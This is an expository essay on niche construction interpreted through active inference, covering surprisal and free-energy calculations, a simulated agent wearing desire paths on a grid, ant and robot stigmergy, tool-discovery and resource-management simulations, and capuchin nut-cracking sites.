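# Niche construction as self-evidencing: how organisms, cultures and AI agents make the world match their expectations

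## What does it mean to make the world match one's expectations?

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their own and each other's surroundings. Beavers dam streams, earthworms alter the structure and chemistry of the soil, and people build roads and put up signs beside them. Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action from neuroscience, developed mainly by Karl Friston at University College London. According to the theory, an animal, a person or a robot has expectations about what it will sense, and everything it does serves to reduce the mismatch between those expectations and what it senses. It can either revise its expectations or act on the world until it senses what it expected. If a change to the world lasts, the surroundings continue to match the expectation long after the work has ended. In 2018, two research groups, both including Friston,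 described niche construction as a way of reducing the mismatch by acting on the world.

### Niche construction in biology

In classical Darwinian theory, the environment changes according to its own laws, and organisms live or die by how well they suit it. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, objected that this reduces the organism to a passive meeting point between genes and environment. They argued that organism and environment "actively codetermine each other", since organisms help to shape the selection pressures that act on them. The biologist John Odling-Smee named this "niche construction" in 1988, and developed the idea with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman in their book *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution* (2003).

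Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, set two criteria for niche construction. The organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, and the modification must influence the selection pressures on some organism, which may be the builder or another species. Whether a population then evolves in response is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The organism does not need to act with a purpose. Snails in the Negev desert, for example, eat lichens that grow inside rock, and in doing so they make soil that supports a desert ecosystem. The activity does not need a genetic basis either. Dairy farming is a custom, and it created the selection that spread the gene variants that let adults digest milk.

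Some of these effects outlast whoever caused them. A dam, with its lake and lodge, can outlast the beavers that built it, leaving later beavers to live in conditions that earlier ones created. Odling-Smee calls the altered surroundings that one generation leaves to the next "ecological inheritance."

An inherited lake can change which beavers survive and breed, and so, over many generations, reshape traits that have nothing to do with building, such as social behaviour or vulnerability to disease. Biologists call this selective niche construction. The lake can also change how an individual kit grows and what it learns, which is called developmental niche construction. Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, uses the water flea to show that the conditions behind the two can differ. A flea that grows up near the predatory larvae of a certain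 fly develops a protective spiked helmet in response to a chemical the larvae release. The chemical is therefore part of the flea's developmental niche, while the larvae, which are the danger, are part of its selective niche. The offspring of exposed fleas may grow the helmet even in water without larvae.

Stotz concludes that neither process is a special case of the other, since one concerns where variation comes from and the other which variants survive. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) instead treats the developmental niche as the part of the selective niche that falls within a lifetime. The disagreement matters less for active inference than for evolutionary theory, because on either view an individual's expectations form and change within a lifetime. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld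 and colleagues, 2018) accordingly covers only developmental niche construction. Its main example is the desire path, a trail that walkers wear across a lawn.

### A closed path

Suppose that a walker takes the same path through a wood each morning and gives "open" a probability of 0.9. One morning a fallen tree blocks it. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer's model gave it:

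surprisal = −ln P(o)

The walker's model gave "closed" a probability of 0.1, so seeing the closed path has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An open path would have had a surprisal of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues point out in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) that surprisal need not involve any feeling of surprise, and that a "belief" in this literature is only a probability distribution, not a conviction that someone could put into words.

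Behind the number 0.9 stands a generative model, the walker's probabilistic expectations about how the world produces sensations. In its simplest form it is a joint probability over hidden states s and observations o:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

Here s might be "tree down" or "way clear", and o is what the walker sees. Fuller versions add plans and adjustable parameters. The generative process is how the world actually works, including a tree with rotten roots that the model doesn't represent. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) specifies the process by two rules. The first, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the second, P(o | s), gives the probability of each observation in a given state. The process and the model can have the same mathematical form but different values for every probability.

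They meet only at the agent's edge, which the theory describes as a Markov blanket: the sensory and active states that statistically separate the inside of a system from its outside. Da Costa and colleagues give the skin as the blanket of the human body. The formal condition is

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The walker senses the outside through light on the retina and acts on it with the muscles of the legs and arms.

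Working from there, an agent usually cannot compute surprisal, because P(o) sums over every hidden state, plan and parameter that could have produced the sight. It can compute variational free energy and reduce that in its place:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Q(s) is the agent's current guess about the hidden state. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this guess is from the best one the model allows. The second term is surprisal, the negative log evidence for the model. Because the divergence is never negative, F is never lower than surprisal. If the walker's guess is 0.40 nats from the best one, F is 2.70 nats. A longer look can reduce F to 2.30 nats, the surprisal, but no further.

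To be less surprised tomorrow, the walker has to change more than the guess. The walker can learn, lowering the probability of "open" to 0.5, so that seeing the fallen tree again has a surprisal of 0.69 nats. Or the walker can keep the probability at 0.9 and clear the tree, so that the next sight is an open path, with a surprisal of 0.11 nats. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy compares this to the choice facing a scientist after a failed prediction, who can adjust the model to fit the samples or intervene to change the samples.

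How far a belief gives way depends on its precision, the confidence placed in it. For a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution,

precision = 1 / variance

For an either-or matter like whether the path is open, Bruineberg and colleagues represent confidence by something close to a count of past sightings. If a walker's 0.9 expectation of an open path rests on nine open mornings and one closed one, another closed morning lowers it to 0.82. If it rests on 900 open mornings and 100 closed ones, it drops only to 0.899. (For one closed morning to lower it to 0.5, it would have to rest on little more than one earlier morning.) Learning therefore does almost nothing to reduce the mismatch between a very precise belief and what the agent sees, so an agent with such beliefs has more to gain from moving the tree.

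### The crooked scientist

Surprisal alone does not settle which option the walker should take. Someone who went on learning until "closed" had a probability of 0.9 would pay 0.11 every morning too, exactly as little as the one who cleared the way. The tie breaks once the agent has a prior preference, an outcome that it treats as probable in advance and therefore acts to bring about. The cost of an outcome is then its surprisal under the preferred distribution:

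cost = −ln P*(o)

This treats wanting as a kind of expecting. Torresan and colleagues use a separate symbol, P*, for the preference distribution, which helps distinguish the two. A walker can predict with near certainty that the tree will still be there tomorrow while holding a preference distribution that gives "open" a probability of 0.9. "Expectation" can mean either the prediction or the preference, and a good deal of confusion about active inference comes from switching between the two meanings.

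Preferences enter the choice of plans through expected free energy, the score that an agent gives to each plan π:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P*(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term is risk, which measures how far the plan's probable outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty H about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states to which the plan may lead. A lower total is better. If the walker leaves the tree where it is, the path will certainly look closed, so risk is 2.30 and ambiguity is zero. If the walker clears it, risk is 0.11 and ambiguity is again zero. A third plan is to come back after dark, when an open path and a blocked one look the same and either impression is equally likely. Its risk is 0.51 and its ambiguity 0.69, for a total of 1.20. The agent favours plans in proportion to e to the power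 −G, so if leaving and clearing were the only options, it would clear the tree nine times in ten. These figures leave out the effort of clearing, which would count only if the preferences also covered sensations such as aching arms. Torresan and colleagues include further terms that favour plans from which the agent would learn about the world.

Without preferences, such an agent acts only to find things out. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that preferences change this, and give the example of a man in a shower. He infers from his sensations that the water is too hot, then adjusts the tap to produce the sensations he expects of a shower. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, an earlier paper by Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), had described this behaviour by saying that if the brain is a scientist, it is "a crooked and fraudulent scientist", committed beforehand to the theory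 "I am alive" and ready to manipulate the experiment until the data fit the theory.

The argument rests on the formula for F. Perception changes Q and so reduces the divergence, but it leaves surprisal unchanged, and only action can lower that. A person with a temperature of 39.8 °C who came to expect 39.8 °C would have a perfectly accurate model and would not survive for long. The walker's surprisal did fall to 0.69 through learning, without any change in the wood, because experience can revise the odds on a path. But the distribution that matters for body temperature is set by the body, whose enzymes work best near 37 °C, and learning can't shift it. So an agent needs to be an honest scientist about trees but a crooked one about fever, keeping its expectation and acting to bring its temperature back in line. Preferences are also the basis of the usual answer to the objection that an agent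 that minimizes surprisal ought to shut itself in a dark, silent room.

The older term for the pattern is self-evidencing. Hohwy takes it from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who applied it to explanations whose support includes the thing they explain. For example, someone sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a stranger passed in the night. The stranger explains the footprint, which is also the evidence that there was a stranger. This circularity is harmless because the observer did not make the footprint. In active inference, the term covers both perceiving and acting to gather or produce evidence for one's own generative model, and the crooked scientist is willing to make the footprint. In a recent book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy extends the idea to human agency in general.

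Pursuing a preferred outcome can mean learning less about the world, at least in a toy case. Torresan and colleagues simulated four agents navigating a small grid, each with a differently specified preference distribution. Agents whose preferences included intermediate goals along the route performed best overall, but they explored less and so learned less about how their actions changed the world.

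### Three ways to get a world that fits

Clearing the tree is only one way to get an open path. *How Individualized Niches Arise* distinguishes three processes: an individual can select an environment (niche choice), change one (niche construction), or adjust itself (niche conformance). Learners use conformance, whereas choice and construction change what the agent will encounter and leave its expectations as they were.

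The walker who moves to a better place takes the lane on the far side of the wood and finds it open, with a surprise of 0.11. Clearing the tree would have done no more to reduce surprise at the next observation. In *The variational ratchet*, Constant and Friston describe a cold animal that may either move towards a source of heat or build a shelter, and either will bring the sensations it expects. However, the walker who moves leaves the tree blocking the path for whoever comes next, whereas a shelter also protects its next occupant from the weather. Laland and colleagues count both moving and altering the surroundings as niche construction, "relocational" and "perturbational" respectively, because a move also exposes an animal to new selection. Reserving the term for alteration is clearer when the question is how surroundings come to reflect those who live in them.

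The remaining way is to change what others do. If a keeper unlocks a gate at eight, the walker might persuade him to come at seven. Kaiser, Gadau and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized social niches in animals*, apply the same distinctions to social life. An animal can select its social environment, adjust its behaviour to the one it has, or change it. They criticise earlier work for tending to lump all of this together as construction. Social change is worth separating from physical change because other people have expectations and preferences too. A cleared path stays clear until another tree falls, but the keeper may forget, resent the request, or come to count on seeing the walker at seven. The new hours may also shut out another walker. Krüger, Anaya-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Individualised niches*, stress that individuals of one species occupy different parts of its niche,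 depending on how they interact with their ecological and social environment.

### Why it matters that the change lasts

Under active inference, any action is a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, a phrase used in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022). The agent predicts the state it will be in and then acts to make the prediction come true. The agent must keep renewing most of these prophecies. For example, a walker who holds a branch aside will find it back in place the next morning.

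Constant and colleagues combine the two ideas. They argue that organisms and whole populations make lasting changes that fit their niches to their prior expectations, and that the altered niches then give their inhabitants precise information. Later experience confirms the model because earlier action made the niche fit it. The walker example shows why it matters that the changes last. Over ten mornings, a walker who neither learns nor acts accumulates 23.0 nats of surprisal. For a walker who lowers the probability of a clear path to 0.5 after the first morning and keeps it there, the total is 8.5. For one who clears the tree on the first morning, it is 3.3, of which 2.3 comes from the initial shock.

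Bruineberg and colleagues place learning and niche construction at opposite ends of one scale. Pure learning occurs when an agent adapts to a world that it doesn't change, and pure niche construction occurs when the world changes to fit an agent that stays the same. In most real cases, the agent and its surroundings both change a little.

Fit here means how well an agent fares in its dealings with its surroundings, which Bruineberg and colleagues measure using free energy. This can diverge from reproductive fitness, since constructed environments can lower reproductive success as well as raise it, as critics of niche construction theory cited by Constant and colleagues point out. Biologists also dispute whether the thesis explains niche construction or redescribes it.

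Through ecological inheritance, the cleared path can also lower surprisal for others, if they too expect it to be open. A newcomer who also gives "open" a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats on the first morning, without having done any of the clearing. A newcomer with no view either way, at 0.5, has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and soon learns to expect what the first walker expected, which is a small example of developmental niche construction. Someone who came for the fallen tree, and gave "open" only 0.1, has a surprisal of 2.30 nats.

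## How does an agent wear a path without planning to?

People who wear a desire path across a lawn usually don't mean to make one, unlike the walker in the wood, who cleared the tree on purpose. Bruineberg and colleagues simulated this with a single artificial agent that repeatedly crosses the same ground. Its steps change the ground, but its generative model doesn't represent this effect.

### The grid and the goal

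The agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid from the bottom left corner towards a goal in the top left. Each square has some probability of looking open or closed, and the agent prefers to avoid closed ones. The direct way to the goal leads through closed squares, while an open route goes round them. The agent always knows which square it is on, but it can see only whether that square is open, so it must visit a square to learn about it. At each move it can go up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each trial lasts 16 moves, after which the agent returns to the start and keeps what it has learned. The longest runs have 32 trials.

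The agent plans only one move ahead, which is too short a view to find a route. Its preferences make up for this. Imagine a drop of dye released at the goal, which spreads from square to square and passes more easily through squares that the agent believes to be open. The agent prefers squares that a lot of the dye reaches. Apart from a constant, the cost of a square is

cost = −ln(share of the dye that reaches the square) + 32 if the square is hard to reach from the start

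A square counts as hard to reach if less than about 5% of a similar drop, released at the start, would arrive there. After every move, the agent recalculates which squares are hard to reach, so it can head for the goal without planning the whole route. Bruineberg and colleagues admit that this form of preference is somewhat arbitrary, but say its details matter little as long as it produces goal-directed behaviour.

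The agent also has a reason to explore, because expected free energy favours squares that would reduce its uncertainty. In an unchanging maze, a fast-learning agent headed straight for the goal on the first trial, then explored nearby instead of resting there. On the second trial it avoided the squares it had found closed. By the third it had found the shortest open route, which it followed from the fourth trial onwards.

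### Two sets of counts

Like the walker's belief about the path, the agent's belief about a square is based on counts of past sightings. Each visit adds one to the count for "open" or "closed", depending on what the agent saw.

The environment has its own pair of counts for each square, and these set the actual odds that the agent will find it open. Here a visit always adds one to "open", whatever the agent saw:

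agent: count for what it observed + 1

environment: count for "open" + 1

The environment's rule stands for long grass, which becomes easier to walk through the more people tread on it.

Suppose a square starts with one count of "closed" and none of "open". After four visits, the probability that it looks open is 4/(1 + 4), or 4/5. If it starts with sixteen counts of "closed", the same four visits raise the probability only to 4/(16 + 4), or 1/5. The starting counts measure how much the ground resists change, and the agent's own starting counts measure how much its beliefs do. An agent with a count of 1/8 on each side gives "open" a probability of 0.5, which drops to 0.1 if it finds the square closed. For an agent with a count of 2 on each side, the same observation lowers the probability only to 0.4. Bruineberg and colleagues call the second kind of agent stubborn.

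On the yielding square, which starts with a single count of "closed", an agent's first visit raises the actual probability of "open" from zero to 1/2. The quick learner now estimates that probability at only 0.1, so it goes elsewhere and never discovers the change. The stubborn agent is slower to accept that the way is closed, so it still gives "open" a fair chance and comes back. Each return raises the probability of "open" further, and a shortcut forms.

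### Quick and stubborn agents on yielding and rigid ground

Bruineberg and colleagues paired each kind of agent with each kind of environment. Their paper gives the environment's starting counts as 1/8 and 1024 in the main text, but as 1 and 16 in the captions to the results. The captions are more reliable, since they describe particular runs and the discussion of the 32-trial results repeats their values. The quick agent's starting count is 1/8 throughout. The stubborn agent's is 2 in the four-trial runs and apparently 4 in the longer ones, although one caption for the longer runs also gives 2.

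The paper is also inconsistent about where paths form. According to one caption, a desire path emerges in every pairing except the quick agent on rigid ground. But in the main text, the stubborn agent on rigid ground finds no open path, and the quick agent on yielding ground opens a new path but does not use it within four trials. The table follows the main text, which fits the arithmetic of the counts better.

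| Agent and ground | Path after four trials | Free energy over 32 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quick agent, rigid ground | Learns the open route that was already there | Lowest of the four |
| Quick agent, yielding ground | Learns the same route and opens a shortcut without using it | Rises sharply at first, then settles |
| Stubborn agent, yielding ground | Wears a shortcut by repeating the same line | Falls slowly but steadily |
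| Stubborn agent, rigid ground | Finds no open route | Stays somewhat raised, with persistent mild surprise |

On yielding ground, the quick agent learns faster than the stubborn one but ends up with an outdated belief, because one look convinces it that a square is closed and it doesn't check again. Learning quickly therefore doesn't guarantee openness to new evidence. The stubborn agent's persistence doesn't always help either. In a maze that never changes, it would try a line parallel to its first, find that closed too, and stop short of the goal.

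Bruineberg and colleagues also plotted how far the agent's beliefs and the ground each moved. When the ground was rigid, nearly all the movement was in the agent's beliefs. When the agent's beliefs shifted quickly and the ground yielded easily, both moved far in the same direction. Each pair of lines meets at the end because the plots measure each line from its own final state, so the meeting point doesn't show that the beliefs and the ground came to agree.

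### The price of a yielding world

Changing the world does not always help an agent reduce surprisal. The stubborn agent did better on yielding ground than on rigid ground, but the quick agent did worse. The quick agent's run on rigid ground had the lowest free energy of all the runs, because it soon learned a clear route and followed it. On yielding ground, every trial altered the maze it was trying to learn, so its model was never quite up to date. Its expected free energy showed that, even late in the run, it still expected to be mildly surprised.

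A model that lags behind the world explains part of this cost. Another part would remain even if the agent knew the odds exactly. The uncertainty about whether a square will look open, when the true probability is p, is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

In the illustration, the yielding square begins fully closed, so its uncertainty is zero. One visit makes p equal to 1/2 and raises the uncertainty to 0.69 nats, the highest possible value. After four visits it is 0.50, the same as for the rigid square, because a square that is open four times in five is as hard to predict as one that is closed four times in five. After sixteen visits it is down to 0.22. A closed square therefore has to become hard to predict before it can become predictably open. An agent that can learn an existing route avoids that stage.

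In this simulation, niche construction helps an agent that can't easily change its beliefs and hurts one that can. This result is narrower than the claim that organisms reduce free energy by shaping their surroundings. It also depends on the maze, which already contained an open route for the fast learner to find. If the agent could learn only that the way was blocked, learning quickly would help much less.

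The result also depends on the rule that treading on a square can only make it more open, which the agent prefers. If treading turned grass to mud instead, the same persistence would have given the stubborn agent a worse path on every trial. The simulation shows that an agent can make its world suit it without intending to when the ground responds in its favour, but it can't show how often real ground responds that way.

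### What the agent does not know

The agent assumes the maze is fixed, so it treats every change as new information about the maze. When a square that used to be closed looks open, the agent revises its belief about the square, but it cannot represent that its own movement opened it. Bruineberg and colleagues could have added a belief that the odds of a square being open depend on the agent's actions. They point out that the agent would then plan the best route and carve it, "a more explicit form of niche construction". They left the belief out because they wanted the path to emerge from exploration and the pursuit of a goal, without being built in.

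The agent's preferences are fixed too. It never comes to like the long way round, as a person might after walking it for years. The ground only reacts to the agent, although Bruineberg and colleagues describe the growing counts in the ground as the environment learning about the agent. The ground forms no expectations about where the agent will go next and does nothing to draw it one way or another.

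Bruineberg and colleagues suggest, without simulating it, that a stubborn agent among flexible ones would keep behaving the same way despite evidence against it, forcing the others to adapt. Suppose that two people meet every day on a narrow path, and each keeps to the side they have most often seen others take. The first has seen others keep left a hundred times, and the second has seen them keep right only twice. After three meetings in which the first keeps left and the second keeps right, the first person's record is 100 to 3 in favour of the left, and the second's is 3 to 2 in favour of the left. From then on both keep left, and neither has any reason to change. The first person has set the custom without persuading anybody, and would have done so even if the right had been the better side.

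### Trails, blocks and canals

In the desire-path simulation, the path could help only the walker who made it. *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) simulates trails that many ants make and use. Colonies of 10 to 70 ants search a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm. An ant that finds food deposits pheromone, a scent chemical, on its way back to the nest, and every ant prefers to move towards stronger scent. The ants therefore form trails that guide other ants to the food, although each ant senses only its immediate surroundings and none plans a trail. Biologists call this kind of coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy.

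Friedman and colleagues moved the food to the other arm every 500 steps, so an established trail then led to an empty place. They also let the pheromone fade, with a probability of 0.01% per step. A trail that lasts too long can be as much of a problem for ants as one that fades too soon. Neither problem arises on the grid, where the goal stays put and squares never close again.

Robots offer a closer test of whether a drive to predict well is enough to make an agent alter its surroundings. *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) describes simulated robots placed among blocks that they could push. Each robot had one neural network to choose its moves and another to predict what its twelve sensors would detect next. An evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the more successful ones, and it rewarded only correct predictions. The method is only loosely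 based on Friston's theory, but it isolates the drive to predict, because the robots had no instructions to build anything.

The robots often built nothing. On the smaller of two grids, with 32 robots and 32 blocks, they had changed the blocks' positions by the end of 14 out of 20 runs. On the larger grid, with 50 of each, they had done so in only 7. In most of the other runs, the robots mainly turned on the spot, which also made their sensor readings easy to predict. When they moved blocks, the arrangement had become stable by the end of the run.

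Kaiser and Hamann then fixed the predictions in advance, so the robots could make them come true only by acting. When every robot always predicted a pair of blocks directly in front of it, the robots moved blocks in every run, and pairs became the most common structure. This is close to the limiting case of the stubborn agent, whose expectations never change. As on the grid, rigid expectations led to more alteration but not to better prediction. With 50 robots and 50 blocks, about 87% of predictions were correct when predictions could evolve and 82% when they were fixed on pairs. The share fell to 64% when the robots predicted blocks in every square they could sense. A fixed expectation can still be accurate if the world already nearly matches it. Robots that always predicted empty squares were right about 91% of the time, since most of the grid was empty.

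The traces agents leave can organise their behaviour without any predictions. *Emergence of Stigmergic Transport in Granular Environments* (2026) describes active agents that move through loose grains and build a network of channels that later guides their movement. In *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026), simulated agents respond to local cues about water, alter the terrain, and then respond to the new flow. Canals form although no agent has a map of them. Earlier construction robots, such as those in the termite-inspired TERMES system, also coordinated through what they had built, but a user specified the final structure. Since the canal and grain models produce lasting, self-reinforcing paths without active inference, a path is weak evidence that its maker was minimising free energy.

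### Agents that plan their alterations

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) distinguishes passive niche construction, which is habitual and unintentional, from active niche construction, which includes deliberate design. The desire path is passive. To design a path, an agent would have to look more than one move ahead, know how its actions change the ground, and make changes that last until it needs them. Each of the later active-inference simulations described below has some of these features, but none has all of them.

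The ability to look further ahead is the easiest to add. The agent in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) first explores a maze, visiting every location before it returns to any, and then plans up to 32 steps ahead to reach a target about 20 steps away. Planning that far ahead would be ample for an 8 by 8 grid. But the agent's task is to learn the maze and find a way through, not to change it.

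Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, simulated an agent that does plan to make something. It moves between two rooms, one with a tool that reaches vertically and the other with a tool that reaches horizontally. Picking up both creates a compound tool that can reach a reward in a corner. The agent considers all 256 sequences of four actions. When it had a correct model of what each action does, it got the reward in the fewest possible steps wherever the reward was, including a corner that required four. Without that knowledge, it found the right tool by exploring and then repeated what had worked. When the reward moved to a corner, it had to discover the compound tool even though it had already learned to use both parts.

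Collis and colleagues call this tool discovery, and reserve "tool innovation" for an agent that works out what kind of tool it needs before making one. They achieved innovation by having the agent represent tools by what they make possible, such as vertical or horizontal reach, so that it could combine the two in its model first. Discovery is much like wearing a path, while innovation is more like designing one. In their simulation, though, the agent's tools return to the rooms they came from when it drops them, so it never lives in surroundings that its earlier work has improved.

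The agent's effects last longer in the simulation in *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues, 2024). At each step the agent either eats, which makes it fuller and reduces the food supply, or abstains, which makes it hungrier and lets the supply recover. It strongly prefers being full and has no preference about how much food is left, so it has a reason to abstain only if it foresees that eating now will leave it hungry later. That foresight requires a model that includes how the agent's own behaviour changes its surroundings, which Bruineberg and colleagues left out.

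Agents that planned three steps ahead but could not learn starved, some because they hardly ate and others because they ate everything. Those that could also learn soon survived the full ten steps of a run. Both groups started with random beliefs about the effects of eating, so the comparison shows that planning is of little use with a wrong model of one's own effects, not that it is useless without learning. Planning still mattered, since agents that looked only one step ahead did poorly even when they learned.

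In the room with food, some agents began with transition probabilities set to 0 or 1, and these ate at every step until the food was gone. Some kept doing this even when Albarracin and colleagues allowed them to learn. On the grid, an agent that ignored the evidence got a shortcut because each step improved the ground, but in the room each meal depleted the supply, and such an agent starved. Confidence in one's expectations helps only if the world changes to match them. The food in this model always grows back, so the agent can't do permanent damage, and it manages a supply without building anything.

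The most recent of these simulations gives agents a way to add things to a shared world. Nomura and Horii (2026), in *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, simulated 14 agents in two groups of seven, with a few links between the groups. At every step each agent creates six artifacts, which are simply points on a plane, and its neighbours may keep them in memory in place of their own. The agent chooses an artifact o that minimizes

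G(o) = −KL[Q(z | o) ‖ P_social(z)] − E[ln P(o | z)]

Here z is the agent's internal representation of the artifact, and P_social is the distribution of representations the agent has come to expect through exchanges with its neighbours. Because of the minus sign, the first term favours artifacts that depart from what the group would expect. The second term penalises artifacts that the agent's own model can't account for. When the agent learns, the first term changes sign, which draws the agent's representations back towards the group's.

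These agents change what they and others will observe, but not to make the world more familiar to the group. Over the first 1,500 of 5,000 steps, the artifacts in each group gathered into a shared arch-shaped pattern. Later, individual agents moved beyond it and made things that nobody else was making. Creation still kept representations and artifacts aligned. Nomura and Horii measured how closely the distances between an agent's representations matched the distances between the artifacts it remembered. This similarity stayed at about 0.65 or above when agents could create and select artifacts, but declined steadily after step 500 when they could do neither.

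Each artifact's score depends on its properties when the agent makes it. The score does not account for how the agent's neighbours will respond, or whether their responses will make the agent's later observations easier to predict. The agent also produces observations directly, without a body or physical material, so nothing corresponds to ground that resists the first few steps.

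## Does the environment learn about the organism in return?

Bruineberg and colleagues described the changes to the ground in their desire-path simulation as a kind of learning. In the same year, Constant and colleagues argued that one can describe any environment this way. On their account, an organism and its surroundings infer each other, and the organism teaches its surroundings what to expect through niche construction.

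### Reading the boundary from the other side

The argument starts from the Markov blanket, the sensory and active states that separate an organism's inside from its outside. The separation holds as long as the inside doesn't directly influence the sensory states and the outside doesn't directly influence the active ones. For example, a walker's beliefs change what reaches the retina only through movement, and a fallen tree changes the walker's steps only through the senses.

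If we swap the labels, so that "inside" means the wood and "sensory" means the walker's movements, each of the two conditions becomes the other, so both still hold. For the wood, the walker's steps are the input, and the light that reaches the walker's eyes is the output.

The next step relies on the free-energy principle, the general claim behind active inference. Under this principle, if a system keeps a Markov blanket and keeps returning to the same states, we can describe its inside as reducing free energy, and so as if it held beliefs about the outside. Swapping inside and outside leaves the blanket intact, so the same description should also fit the outside. Constant and colleagues conclude that, mathematically, organism and niche must be inferring each other.

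Both free energies then have the same form, as Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, set out:

organism: F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

niche: F = KL[Q(m) ‖ P(m | a)] − ln P(a)

The formula for the organism is the one used for the walker. In the formula for the niche, m is the organism's internal state, a is its action, and the physical condition of the niche serves as the guess Q(m). The last term is the surprisal of an action, which Constant, Clark and colleagues use to measure affordance, the psychologist's term for an action that the surroundings make possible. If nine walkers in ten keep to a worn trail and the tenth pushes through the nettles beside it, the surprisal for the niche is 0.11 nats for keeping to the trail and 2.30 nats for pushing through the nettles.

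Constant and colleagues propose a lemma that both free energies are lowest when the inside and the outside show generalised synchrony, meaning that the state of one corresponds to a definite state of the other. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam do this because each one's swing shakes the beam and so nudges the other. The proof, which they label heuristic, covers only identical synchrony, where both sides go through the same states. Each side then has the same model of the other and every guess is correct, so the divergence term disappears from both formulas and only surprisal is left.

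This result is weaker than it may seem. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that a walker and a wood don't go through the same states, but they extend the result to such unlike pairs without a proof. Correct guesses also don't make events probable. Even with a perfect guess about the blocked path, the walker still had the full surprisal of seeing it. And the lemma derives low free energy from synchrony, so it doesn't guarantee that an organism and its niche will ever synchronise.

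### Two songbirds

Constant and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a simulation that Friston and Frith developed as a model of communication. Two artificial songbirds have the same generative model of song but start with different expectations. Each sings for two seconds and then listens. When the birds are too far apart to hear each other, their songs diverge, because the model is chaotic and magnifies small differences. When they can hear each other, their expectations come to match exactly, and together they produce one continuous song.

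In another version, the birds also learn a parameter that controls the song's structure. One bird starts with more precise beliefs about it, and the other bird's estimate moves towards the first bird's over successive exchanges. Constant and colleagues then let one bird stand for an organism and the other for its environment. The organism has to learn an environment with precise beliefs, while an environment with imprecise beliefs adapts to the organism, much like the rigid and yielding ground on the grid. Constant and colleagues also propose adding the organism's and environment's free energies to score how well the two suit each other.

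The simulated birds synchronise under very favourable conditions. Each bird's environment is another bird, which has the same model, has expectations of its own and can answer. These conditions are close to those the proof assumes, so we can't infer from the simulation whether the result also holds for a lawn, which has no model of anything.

### What slow surroundings store

Constant and colleagues use the symmetry mainly to explain how surroundings come to hold information. An organism revises its guesses from moment to moment, while soil, stone and buildings change slowly. These slow-changing surroundings retain the effects of what many visitors do in common and lose most of the effects of what they do differently. For example, a trail forms on a lawn where hundreds of people take the same route, while one walker's detour barely leaves a mark.

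A newcomer can then learn from the result. Suppose they know there is a café beyond a park, but it is equally likely to lie in any of eight directions. Their uncertainty is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If a worn trail points the right way nine times in ten, seeing it reduces the uncertainty to 0.52 nats. Constant and colleagues call such a reduction salience. They argue that organisms "upload" to their surroundings part of the work of finding out what deserves attention, so they can use simpler models that take less energy to run. They also speculate that a place can become too salient. If everyone learns from it and it no longer changes in response to anyone, it may stop suiting those who depend on it.

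Constant and colleagues take their main example from the primatologist Dorothy Fragaszy's work on bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil. The monkeys crack palm nuts by placing them on a stone or log anvil and striking them with another stone. Young monkeys find this hard to learn because the nut has to stay in place when hit hard enough to break. They spend a lot of time watching adults and imitating them with smaller stones and pieces of nut. Adults also leave hammer stones, bits of shell and an oily film at the anvils. These traces last for years, even in harsh weather, and they attract young monkeys to the sites and keep them practising. Constant and colleagues maintain that watching and imitating would not be enough without these traces.

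In their terms, each nut an adult cracks makes the site a more precise source of information. The hammer stone is a physical resource, and the oil and shells around it are evidence that stones found there are good for cracking nuts. What one generation leaves behind from its meals makes learning easier for the next, which is a concrete example of ecological inheritance.

But only the young monkey is inferring anything here. Oil builds up on the anvil because oily nuts break there, and it would build up just the same if no monkey noticed it. Constant and colleagues report no measurements of free energy in monkeys or at anvils, and they say their approach can so far only be used to make predictions. One prediction that seems to follow from the example is that young monkeys would learn more slowly at anvils that someone kept clean, even if they could watch adults just as often.

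### Notebooks, alarms and spices

People store far more in their surroundings than capuchins do. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that tools can be part of a person's mind. On their view, a notebook is part of someone's thinking if it does something we would count as thinking had it happened in the head. Constant, Clark and colleagues connect this idea to niche construction, and distinguish "offloading" from the more thorough "uploading". Someone who sticks a note on the front door as a reminder to buy milk is offloading a single task. Uploading occurs when the niche takes over the whole job, as when nearly everybody keeps phone numbers in a phone, and later generations can inherit the arrangement.

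A diary helps its user by storing addresses they would otherwise have to remember, setting out the week in a workable order, and making missed appointments less likely. An alarm also relieves its user of deciding when to pay attention, so a traveller who sets one for two hours before a flight can stop checking the time.

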